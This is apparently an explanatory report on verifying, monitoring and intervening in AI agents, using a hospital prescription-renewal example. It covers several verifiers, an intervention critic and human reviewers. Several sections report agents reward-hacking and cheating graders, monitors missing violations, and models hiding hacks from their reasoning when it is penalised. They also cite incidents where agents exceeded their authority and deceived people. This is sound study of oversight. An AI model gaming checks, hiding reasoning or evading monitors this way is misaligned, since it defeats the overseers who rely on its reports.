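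## Tests of verifiers: checking what the agent did

A hospital that knows how often its agent succeeds still has to judge each renewal. It can do this with a verifier, which is a program, model or person that checks whether a run achieved its goal within the rules. An agent usually assesses itself based on what it has already seen, but a verifier can collect its own evidence, for instance by reading the order in the pharmacy's database.

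The timing of a check determines what it can prevent. Before an action, a verifier can block a wrong drug order, but it can't check the result and has to decide quickly. During a run, it can compare each step with the earlier ones and stop the remaining steps. After the run, it can examine everything the agent changed, but by then the pharmacy may have dispensed the drug.

### Checking a proposed action

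*Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that checks an action after the agent proposes it and before the software carries it out. TrustBench computes a trust score from two numbers. One is the agent's stated confidence, recalibrated on earlier answers that a judge model has graded. The other comes from checks that don't require knowing the right answer, such as whether the agent cites valid sources, whether its information is recent and whether the action breaks a safety rule. Confidence is weighted 0.3 and the checks 0.7, so an agent with a recalibrated confidence of 0.9 and a check score of 0.4 gets 0.27 + 0.28 = 0.55. The system then proceeds, warns or blocks, depending on how the score compares with its thresholds.

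An add-on for each field supplies that field's rules. The healthcare add-on looks for evidence from trusted sources like PubMed, a database of medical papers, and can limit how old clinical guidelines may be. A similar age limit for laboratory values would catch the metformin patient's outdated kidney test, even if the agent was confident.

Sharma and colleagues collected actions that were harmful when agents ran without checks. Recalibrated confidence alone reduced the number of harmful actions only slightly, while the full system cut it to 10% to 13% of the original. The median check took less than 200 milliseconds. Using an add-on outside its own field raised the rate of harm by 25% to 35%.

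These results are weaker evidence about agents than they sound. The tasks came from question sets in medicine, finance and general knowledge, so a "harmful action" was typically a bad answer, such as an unsafe dosage recommendation. A filter that blocked every action would also have removed all the harm, so it matters how many harmless actions the system blocked. Sharma and colleagues don't report that number, though they do report that task completion stayed high.

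### Rules about the order of actions

Some harm comes from a sequence of actions that each look acceptable. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an instruction hidden in an email or web page that steers an agent through ordinary tool calls to a harmful result. Most existing defenses apply rules to one call at a time. Reading a patient's record and sending a message are both normal for the renewal agent, but it shouldn't read a record and then send that record to an address it found in an email.

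Agent-C enforces rules about such sequences. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created a small formal language for writing these rules in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. For example, a rule might require the renewal agent to read a kidney test from this patient that is less than a year old before it writes a metformin order.

When the agent proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the record of the run so far. It then checks whether the extended run would still obey the rules, using a solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold. If the run would break a rule, the language model has to write a different call. The rules can also refer to data that the agent hasn't looked up. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, which the shop's policy forbade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though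 its instructions included the policy. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

On the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, Agent-C raised rule compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The agents still failed 25% to 29% of the tasks, even though they broke no rules.

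The 100% follows from the design, because a call that breaks a rule never runs. But this guarantee covers only the rules that somebody wrote. Kamath and colleagues found that leading language models can translate a written policy into formal rules, which saves work, but Agent-C would enforce a mistranslated rule just as strictly. A rule about the age of a test also doesn't work if the laboratory recorded the wrong date.

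*Soteria* (2026) attaches a contract to each tool, with one condition on the tool's input and another on its output. The hospital could require its dose calculator to return a dose below a fixed maximum, so that a fault in the calculator itself would show up before the agent used the result.

### Criteria written before the run is seen

Formal rules work for requirements that someone can state exactly. For the rest, developers often ask a language model to read the finished run and judge whether it succeeded. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which does this for agents that operate websites.

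The verifier first writes a list of criteria from the task alone. When the researchers had a model write and score the criteria in a single call, it tailored them to what the agent had done. The criteria shouldn't overlap, so that the verifier doesn't deduct points several times for one early mistake. Some criteria are conditional. If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if those are sold out, each case has its own criterion and only one will apply.

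The researchers also had to stop the model from inventing requirements the task never mentioned. In the renewal agent's case, the patient asks only for another 90 days of metformin, so criteria based on that request might not include a recent kidney test. The hospital would have to add its own rules to the task description.

Next, the verifier rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, then examines the most relevant ones for that criterion. An important message may appear in only one of several hundred screenshots, and a judge that looks at just the last few would miss it. The verifier scores each criterion twice, first from the record of the agent's actions and then with the screenshots, which exposes claims that the screenshots contradict.

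It reports process and outcome separately. The process score is

points earned / points available,

counting only the criteria that apply. The outcome is a yes or no to the question of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login page, with no password to enter, gets full marks for process and fails on outcome.

Suppose a hospital judges a renewal on five criteria worth two points each, and the metformin run fails only the one about a current kidney test. Its process score is 8/10, or 0.8. In one of their tests, Rosset and colleagues counted human process scores of 0.8 or more as successes, so this run would just pass by that standard. A hospital could give the kidney criterion more weight, or fail any run that does not meet it.

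Because criteria written in advance can't list every way a task can go wrong, a separate pass looks for side effects nobody asked for, such as a warranty added to a purchase. Such a side effect almost always makes the outcome a failure, and it lowers the process score according to its severity. In a prescription renewal, this pass could reveal that the old prescription is still active alongside the new one.

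### How often it accepts a failure

The researchers compared the verifier with two earlier judges on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. Microsoft's experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators from an outside firm labelled another 106. The table shows false acceptances (failed runs that the judge accepted) as a share of all failed runs, and false rejections (successful runs that it rejected) as a share of all successful runs.

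| Judge and its model | False acceptances, Microsoft's set | False rejections, Microsoft's set | False acceptances, outside set | False rejections, outside set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

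The 1% is probably too optimistic, and the 8% from the outside set is a fairer estimate. The researchers used Microsoft's set to test successive designs, and the reported rates imply that it contained only about 60 failed runs, so 1% is less than one run on average.

Part of the improvement comes from the newer model. With GPT-5.2, the older judges also accepted far fewer failures, but they rejected about half of the successes on Microsoft's set. They still accepted more than a quarter of the failures on the outside set, which supports the researchers' view that the design matters too.

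The Universal Verifier rejects nearly a third of successful runs. At that rate, a hospital using it to check prescription renewals would send almost one in three correct renewals to a pharmacist, which is safe but expensive.

The choice of verifier can also change an agent's apparent success rate. On the WebVoyager benchmark, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded on 90.6% of tasks according to the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier. On WebTailBench, a newer set of web tasks, the figures were 62.5% and 39.9%.

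### When people disagree

These error rates treat human labels as correct, but the annotators often disagreed. Rosset and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ measures agreement beyond chance, so if two people agree on 80% of runs and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. On the outside set, κ for outcomes was 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators and 0.58 between the verifier and their combined labels. For process, it was 0.36 to 0.45 between annotators and 0.43 for the verifier. The verifier therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but that isn't a high standard, and a hospital may want a verifier that is more reliable than a typical annotator.

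Some disagreement is about what the task requires, such as whether an agent may book a restaurant table through a different website from the one the user named. The researchers assumed that most users would accept this unless they had said otherwise. When they applied their own guidelines to 30 runs that annotators for another benchmark had labelled successful, they counted 8 as failures.

People also overlook failures. After judging the outside runs, the annotators saw the verifier's verdicts and reasons, and they changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly always from success to failure. The researchers report that in these cases the verifier had identified a failure the annotator had missed. That is plausible, but some annotators may simply have deferred to a confident explanation. A pharmacist who checks renewals should probably record a judgment before reading the verifier's.

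### Inspecting files and databases

Screenshots are limited evidence, because a screen may show the text an agent typed even if the agent never saved the file. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, present a verifier of the same name that can inspect the computer itself after the agent has finished.

VeriCUA checks which applications, folders and databases are available before writing its requirements, whereas the Universal Verifier writes its criteria from the task alone. Checking first helps VeriCUA find where an unfamiliar application stores its data. Each compulsory requirement must follow from the user's instruction, so that VeriCUA doesn't add conditions to suit what it finds.

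The verifier then chooses checks one at a time, such as reading a file, querying a database or taking a new screenshot. It can read but not write, and its software compares the relevant data before and after the checks to confirm that they changed nothing.

It separates evidence about the state of the computer from the agent's own statements. The agent's message that the task is complete can suggest where to look but can't satisfy a requirement. A requirement is marked as met if stored data confirms it once, as unmet if two separate checks contradict it, and as unknown otherwise.

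VeriCUA judges a run successful if it finds that every compulsory requirement was met, and failed if it finds that any was unmet. Otherwise it abstains. For a prescription renewal, it would read the new order and the status of the old prescription from the hospital's database, and ignore the agent's claim that both were in order. If the database didn't respond, VeriCUA would abstain and a pharmacist could check the renewal.

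In one test, an agent had to record a single video on a phone but recorded three clips and reported success. A plain judge and an automatically written checking program both accepted the run. VeriCUA found all three clips in the phone's media store and rejected the run.

Sun and colleagues ran the same comparison on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard). The plain judge saw only the instruction and the final screenshot, so it was not a strong baseline.

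| | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptances, plain judge | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| False acceptances, checking program | 16.9% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| False acceptances, VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| Successful runs that VeriCUA accepted | 87.9% | 71.3% | 60.0% |
| Runs that VeriCUA decided | 82% | 78% | 70% |
| Correct verdicts among decided runs | 95.1% | 88.7% | 91.6% |

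The AndroidWorld rates come from only about 40 failed runs, of which VeriCUA accepted 3 and the plain judge accepted 6. VeriCUA's true rate of accepting failed runs could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. Its improvement over the plain judge in all three environments is better evidence than any one rate.

Some of the false acceptances may have been correct. On OSWorld, VeriCUA accepted 28 runs that the benchmark's official checker had marked as failures, but Sun and colleagues found that the checker was wrong about roughly 18 of them. Excluding those 18 would lower the false acceptance rate from 13.9% to about 5%. The same correction could improve the figures for the other two judges.

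Access to stored data mainly helped VeriCUA reach a decision. On AndroidWorld, when it could use only the screen, it decided 45% of runs instead of 82%, and it still accepted 3 failures. Abstaining is therefore important for keeping its false acceptances low.

The advantage was smaller when VeriCUA had only recordings of past runs. On the hard part of a set with human labels, VeriCUA using Gemini 3 Flash was right 70.4% of the time, and a judge that made a single call to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was right 69.7% of the time. On the full set, the judge was right 89.7% of the time, compared with 87.2% for VeriCUA. A hospital that keeps only recordings might therefore do as well with a better model and a simpler method. VeriCUA also took longer and used more tokens than the checking program on AndroidWorld, with 97 seconds and about 39,000 tokens per check compared with 60 seconds and 16,000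 tokens.

### What an acceptance is worth

A pharmacist doesn't need the share of failures that the verifier accepts so much as the chance that an accepted run is right. That also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If a is the share of successful runs that the verifier accepts, f the share of failed runs it accepts, and s the agent's success rate, then

Pr(success | accepted) = as / (as + f(1 − s)).

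In VeriCUA's results on AndroidWorld, the verifier accepted 88% of successful runs (a = 0.88) and 7.7% of failed runs (f = 0.077). If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that an accepted run succeeded is 0.792/(0.792 + 0.0077), or 99%. If the agent succeeds 20% of the time, the chance is 0.176/(0.176 + 0.0616), or 74%. The table applies the same rates to 1,000 runs.

| Agent's success rate | Runs accepted | Accepted runs that are right | Successful runs not accepted |
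|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 238 | 74% | 24 |
| 50% | 479 | 92% | 60 |
| 90% | 800 | 99% | 108 |
| 98% | 864 | 99.8% | 118 |

When the verifier accepts a run, the odds that the run succeeded are multiplied by a/f, here 0.88/0.077, or about 11. For a strong agent, odds of 9 to 1 become about 103 to 1, but for a weaker agent, odds of 1 to 4 become only about 3 to 1. A verifier therefore can't make a poor agent trustworthy unless the verifier accepts very few failures. If the true false-acceptance rate were 20%, near the upper end of what the AndroidWorld data allow, only 52% of the weaker agent's accepted runs would be correct.

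With a good agent, the verifier's main drawback is unnecessary review. At a success rate of 90%, the verifier holds back 200 of the 1,000 runs, and 108 of those are correct.

This calculation should use the agent's success rate on similar cases. The agent in an earlier example failed 80% of the time on patients with outdated kidney tests, so for those patients the verifier's acceptance means much less than the overall success rate suggests.

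### Mistakes shared by agent and verifier

The calculation also assumes that the verifier is as good at catching failures in difficult cases as in others. Suppose that, for patients with outdated tests, it accepts 88% of both correct and wrong renewals because it relies on the old kidney value, as the agent does. Then a/f is 1 for these patients, and the verifier's acceptance doesn't change the probability that a renewal is correct.

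A verifier is more likely to miss an agent's violations if the two are based on similar models. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports on a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored runs by its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. When given the record of actions, the monitor missed 19% of the runs that contained a violation. The institute warns that models from one family may have the same blind spots. The simulation doesn't show how much of the 19% was due to shared blind spots, because that would require comparing the monitor with one from another family.

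In VeriCUA's live tests, the agents and the verifier both ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Reading stored data provides some protection against shared mistakes, since whether a file exists doesn't depend on which model checks. It wouldn't protect the metformin patient, because the old kidney value is in the database. A fixed rule about the kidney test's age would be a useful complement, because it doesn't depend on any model's judgment.

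### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent can also satisfy a verifier without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan measured how often agents did this in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, and Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were among the models at 10% or more. Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for almost zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day.

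Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate among the models, at 11%, and Grok's was 78%. A hospital can't assume that either figure applies to prescriptions.

Agents can also cheat automatic graders of mathematics. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, describes an experiment in which 100 Gemini agents worked on 71 conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that graded their work, and the trick spread to other agents within 27 minutes. The researchers had told the agents not to cheat, but 14% did. About a quarter of the agents reported the cheating.

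Training can encourage this behavior. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes the incentives of an agent that is rewarded for finishing its task and penalized when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. Suppose the permitted method earns 1 point 60% of the time, while a forbidden shortcut earns 1 point 95% of the time. If the monitor detects the shortcut with probability d, and detection subtracts 1 point, the shortcut earns 0.95 − d on average, compared with 0.60 for the permitted method. Training then favors the shortcut unless the monitor catches it at least 35% of the time.

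A penalty of 5 points would lower that threshold to 7%. But Baum argues that further training could make an agent less safe, because it can also make the agent better at avoiding detection. In this view, better monitors help, but developers have to keep improving them as agents get better at evading them. The argument is theoretical, and the low rates for some recent models suggest that developers can at least reduce the problem in tests.

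If a supplier trains its agent against a verifier, the verifier's old error rates may no longer apply. For example, if the verifier went from accepting 7.7% of failed runs to accepting 50%, only 31% of the accepted runs from the agent that succeeds 20% of the time would be right, down from 74%. A hospital therefore needs a check that its supplier hasn't used in training, and pharmacists should review some accepted runs as well as the rejected ones.

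Counts of cheating have the same weakness as the verifiers, because cheating has to be detected before it can be counted. The UK institute, AISI, uses a language model to read whole runs and calls its results lower bounds, since the model may miss cases. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its own tool found, but this check can't reveal the cases the tool missed.

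So far, agents seem to have left evidence of what they did. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. No agent in the documented incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. However, an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to appear in such a collection.

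### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read that reasoning during the run. *CoT Monitoring*, which OpenAI published in 2025, reports that GPT-4o was very effective at detecting reward hacking by reading a more advanced model's reasoning during training. The more advanced model often wrote down its plan to get around the task. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google also considers this kind of monitoring one of its most effective techniques.

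But training can make the reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run in which the model's reasoning was exposed to a penalty for reward hacking. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

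In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the model's silence about hacks in the other run. A monitor that counted only the hacks the model mentioned would have shown an improvement in that run while hacking was probably increasing. Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason. The experiment involved one small run that wasn't part of any released model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

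Even without this kind of training, models leave things out of their explanations. Exame describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are old, but the experiment shows that a model's explanation can omit what decided its answer.

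Seeing an agent's reasoning can make a monitor worse. In the UK simulation, the share of violating runs that GPT-6.2 Astra missed rose from 19% to 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI didn't publish the number of runs or an explanation for the increase. The reasoning may have given a plausible excuse for actions the monitor would otherwise have flagged. In other experiments, however, reasoning helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone didn't reveal.

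A hospital could start a review when the agent's reasoning looks suspicious, but never cancel one because the reasoning looks reassuring. In the metformin case, the agent might write that the patient's kidney function is adequate for the dose. A verifier that reads this first may look no further, whereas one that starts with the laboratory record will see that the kidney test is eighteen months old.

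## Intervention experiments: whether acting on a warning helps

Suppose a monitor warns, halfway through a prescription renewal, that the agent will probably fail. The hospital could undo the agent's last step, tell the agent to reconsider, or call a pharmacist. Any of these might rescue a failing run, but if the warning is wrong, it may spoil a renewal that was going well. A monitor's accuracy doesn't show which effect is larger, so researchers have to act on the warnings and count how many runs are rescued and how many are spoiled.

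### A good predictor that made agents worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small critic model to predict at each step of a run whether the run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on steps from unseen tasks. When the predicted risk passed 60%, the software intervened, up to three times per run. One version undid the agent's latest action and let the agent try again, while the other kept the action and added a message that the action might lead to failure. The researchers tested each version with the critic's raw scores and with recalibrated ones, giving four variants.

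| Benchmark | Agent's model | Success without the critic | Success with the critic (four variants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
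| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No variant beat the agent alone on HotpotQA or GAIA. MiniMax-M2.1 lost 26 to 29 percentage points on HotpotQA and at least 30 on GAIA. Gains appeared only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed. The largest was 2.8 points for Qwen-3-8B (p = 0.014), but the test was one-sided and this was the best of four variants. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as evidence of the effect's direction, not as a precise estimate of its size.

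### Recovered and disrupted runs

Running the same N tasks with and without the critic sorts them into four groups.

| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without the critic | A | C (recovered) |
| Succeeds without the critic | B (disrupted) | D |

The change in the success rate is (C − B)/N. Let p be the failure rate without the critic, r the share of failing runs that the intervention recovers, C/(A + C), and d the share of successful runs that it disrupts, B/(B + D). Then

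change in success rate = pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive when p(r + d) > d, or

p > d/(r + d).

If the intervention disrupts successes at the same rate as it recovers failures, it helps only when the agent fails more than half the time.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates in a pilot before switching a critic on. In their own pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen-3-8B, the failure rate was 89%, the recovery rate 12% and the disruption rate 56%. The expected gain in success rate is therefore 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points. With the same recovery and disruption rates, an agent that failed 40% of the time would lose 0.60 × 0.56 − 0.40 × 0.12, or about 29 points. At these rates, the critic is expected to help only if the agent fails more than 0.56/0.68, or about 82%, of the time.

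The 56% disruption rate seems to rest on about 16 successful runs, which is 10.7% of the 150 runs (50 tasks, three runs each). The true rate could be between about 33% and 77%, which would put the break-even point between 73% and 87%. A pilot on a good agent has the opposite problem, because it contains few failures from which to estimate the recovery rate.

The condition is also true by definition for the runs that supplied the rates, so it only predicts something when the hospital applies those rates to other runs. The ALFWorld pilot correctly predicted the direction of the result on the full 202 tasks. But the 29-point loss is based on the assumption that an agent with a 40% failure rate would respond to interruptions exactly as this one did, and it probably wouldn't. Vasudev and colleagues expect the rates to transfer poorly between kinds of task.

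The paper's pooled counts are hard to reconcile with its success rates. It lists 58 recovered runs and 13 disrupted ones for GLM-4.7 on HotpotQA and GAIA, which should mean a clear gain, yet GLM-4.7 did no better with the critic on either benchmark. The success rates are probably more reliable.

Some runs would switch between success and failure even without a critic, because agents vary from run to run. Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of HotpotQA questions correctly in a single run, and 68% when the researchers kept the better of two runs. If both were ordinary runs, the agent would get about 11% of questions wrong the first time and right the second, and about as many right and then wrong. With the critic, one set of 100 questions had 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions, so these disruptions may just be ordinary variation. A hospital that runs a pilot should also repeat the tasks without the critic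 as a control. But ordinary variation can't explain what happened to MiniMax-M2.1.

### How the interruptions did harm

In the disrupted runs, the critic always intervened during the first two steps, on questions the agent would have answered almost immediately. When asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*, for example, the agent had the answer, but the critic objected and the agent started a search. The critic objected to the search too, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax-M2.1 on HotpotQA, the share of runs that ended with no answer rose from 3% to 46%.

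A critic with an AUROC of 0.94 can still interrupt many good runs, because it can rank runs well while giving the good ones scores above the threshold. In the set of 100 questions above, Qwen-3-8B alone failed 42, but 78 runs with the critic triggered three interventions. At least 36 of those 78 runs were on questions the agent could answer by itself. The AUROC was also measured on only 21 test tasks.

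Better timing helped little. Without intervention, Qwen-3-8B had a success rate of 57% on HotpotQA. Intervening at random, as often as the critic did, lowered it to 49%. The success rate was 51% with the critic, 54% with the critic at a threshold of 70%, and 53% with a rule that allowed interventions only after the fifth step. The differences between these policies are too small to rank them, but all of the policies did worse than no intervention.

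Even if the software had predicted failures perfectly and intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success on HotpotQA would have risen by only 4 to 8 points, depending on the agent. Running each task twice and keeping the better run would have added 7 to 11 points, but this assumes a perfect judge. When two runs of a question ended differently, the critic chose the right one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and in 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B.

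The results apply mainly to crude interventions. Only 30 tasks came from GAIA, all the agents ran in one software framework, and the standard warning gave no reason. Vasudev and colleagues also tried a more specific warning, which the agent's own model wrote after reading the run. On HotpotQA, it raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 50% to 54%, still below its rate without a critic, and lowered MiniMax-M2.1's from 37% to 25%. Many HotpotQA questions also take one step to answer, whereas a renewal always takes several, so an early interruption may do less damage there.

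### The value of intervening

The break-even condition counts every failure as equally bad and every intervention as free. A hospital can't accept either assumption. Lin and colleagues define a more general quantity, the intervention advantage, for a run with history hₜ:

value of intervening = E[U | hₜ, intervene] − E[U | hₜ, continue],

where U is the utility of the outcome, including the cost of the intervention, and E is the expected value. If a success is worth 1, a failure is worth 0 and intervening is free, the average of this value over all runs is pr − (1 − p)d again.

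Suppose two renewals each have a 20% risk of a wrong dose. In the first, the agent is about to save a draft that a pharmacist will open tomorrow anyway, and correcting a wrong dose then takes 5 units of time and trouble. In the second, it is about to send an order for collection within the hour, and the loss from a wrong dose is 500 units on the same scale because nobody can take back swallowed tablets. A pharmacist's check now takes 3 units and finds 80% of errors.

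- For the draft, the value of checking is 0.2 × 0.8 × 5 − 3 = −2.2.
- For the order, it is 0.2 × 0.8 × 500 − 3 = 77.

The hospital should let the first run continue and stop the second, although a monitor would give both the same score. Checking is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds 75% for the draft and 0.75% for the order. A single alarm threshold for the whole run would therefore be wrong for at least one of these steps.

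Intervening can also have low value when risk is very high. Once the patient has taken the wrong dose for a week, the monitor may estimate a near-certain failure, but pausing the agent changes nothing, although calling the patient still might help. Lin and colleagues therefore use recoverability, whether the run can still end well, to distinguish two histories with equal risk.

The value of intervening is hard to measure because each run shows only what happened with the intervention or without it. When the hospital stops an order, it never learns what would have happened if the order had gone through. In a simulation, researchers can save the state at step t and continue from it many times, both with and without the intervention. Lin and colleagues note that the field still lacks standard estimators and benchmarks for this value.

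### An intervention that worked

A method from Salesforce improved agents using a warning that is much easier to produce, the agents' own stated confidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) had the agent attach a confidence score and a sentence about what it was unsure of to every action it proposed. Both stay in the agent's memory, so later steps can take earlier doubts into account.

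If the confidence is below a threshold, usually between 0.8 and 0.95, the agent holds off on the action. It reads its own stated concern and produces three new proposals, each with a confidence score. The method adds up the scores of proposals for the same action and divides by three. Suppose the renewal agent doubts whether it has a current kidney value. Two of the new proposals order a test, with confidence 0.8 and 0.7, and the third computes the dose, with confidence 0.9. The test scores 0.5 and the dose 0.3, so the agent orders the test.

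Zhang and colleagues compared the method and its parts on 140 tasks each from ALFWorld and WebShop.

| Method | Success on ALFWorld | Success on WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Reflection at every step, without confidence | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Majority vote among six samples at every step | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Confidence in memory only | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection at low confidence only | 72.9% | 38.6% |
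| Memory and reflection | 74.3% | 42.9% |

On ALFWorld, the full method recovered 20 of the 51 tasks that the agent alone had failed (39%) and disrupted 5 of the 89 it had completed (6%). A split as uneven as 20 to 5 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. At these rates, intervening prevents more failures than it causes if the agent alone fails more than 13% of tasks. In the critic's pilot, that threshold was 82%.

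Several differences could explain the contrast. The agent reconsiders before it acts, so there is nothing to undo and no failed attempt to confuse it. It receives a specific concern, whereas the critic usually gave only a generic warning. It also compares several proposals, which can include the original action. Vasudev and colleagues argue that recovery and disruption depend mainly on the agent. The Salesforce result suggests that the design of the intervention also matters a great deal, but the two studies used different models and agent software, so separating these explanations would require testing both interventions on the same agent.

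Acting on doubt can help even when the doubt is often mistaken, as long as a false alarm does little harm. If the first action was right, the new proposals will often repeat it and the run continues unchanged. This could reconcile the result with Kaddour and colleagues' finding that doubt during a run was about equally common in successes and failures. In one test with a threshold of 0.9, the agent reflected on 77% of its steps, so reflection was hardly limited to the dangerous ones. Much of the benefit may come from comparing proposals, since majority voting alone achieved more than half of the full gain on ALFWorld.

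Zhang and colleagues also describe how reflection fails. In one disrupted run, the agent had correctly found a pen on a desk, but reflection raised the possibility that it was a pencil, and the agent searched a drawer until it ran out of steps. In other runs, reflection led the agent to adopt a bad plan. Confidence often rose more during reflection in failed runs than in successful ones, a pattern they call "delusional confirmation". A monitor that relied on the higher score after reflection would overrate those failed runs.

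For the metformin patient, the method can stop the dose only if the agent expresses doubt about the old kidney value. If the agent reports a confidence of 0.97 and no concerns, the method allows the dose.

### When the agent should ask

An agent can also stop and ask the patient a question, or hand the case to a pharmacist or physician. Asking disrupts little, because an unnecessary question doesn't make a correct renewal wrong. However, it causes delay and takes up the attention of whoever has to answer.

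People seem to want agents to ask at roughly the points where the value of intervening is high. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants who supervised agents operating a screen were happy to delegate searches and settings, but wanted to make financial and other hard-to-reverse decisions themselves. They also expected the agent to ask when several options were reasonable.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people who used a web agent also wanted it to ask them questions, especially if it collected them into one interruption. The researchers doubt that an agent could ask about every choice without becoming a burden, but small choices mattered. When the agent calculated a family's savings from annual aquarium passes, it assumed that the family lived outside the state. Only two of the twelve participants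 noticed, one of them because the agent had asked.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Handing a case to a person helps only if the person finds the mistake. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed them but contained a silent defect in two. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

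Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, and in 79% of the misses they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor basis for deciding which approvals need a second review.

Idleness doesn't explain the misses, since in 65 of the 71 cases the participant did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. In 23 of those 65, the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. For a pharmacist, a generic check would be confirming that the dose matches the recorded kidney value. In one task, the agent's code was meant to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example didn't reveal the defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero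 and wasn't. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they failed to recognize it.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't prove that slower review would catch more defects, because repairing a defect also takes time. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%. The study detected no difference based on experience with AI agents.

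A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. If it holds, people checking a reliable agent's renewals in a hospital may miss the wrong ones, because long series of correct renewals come between them.

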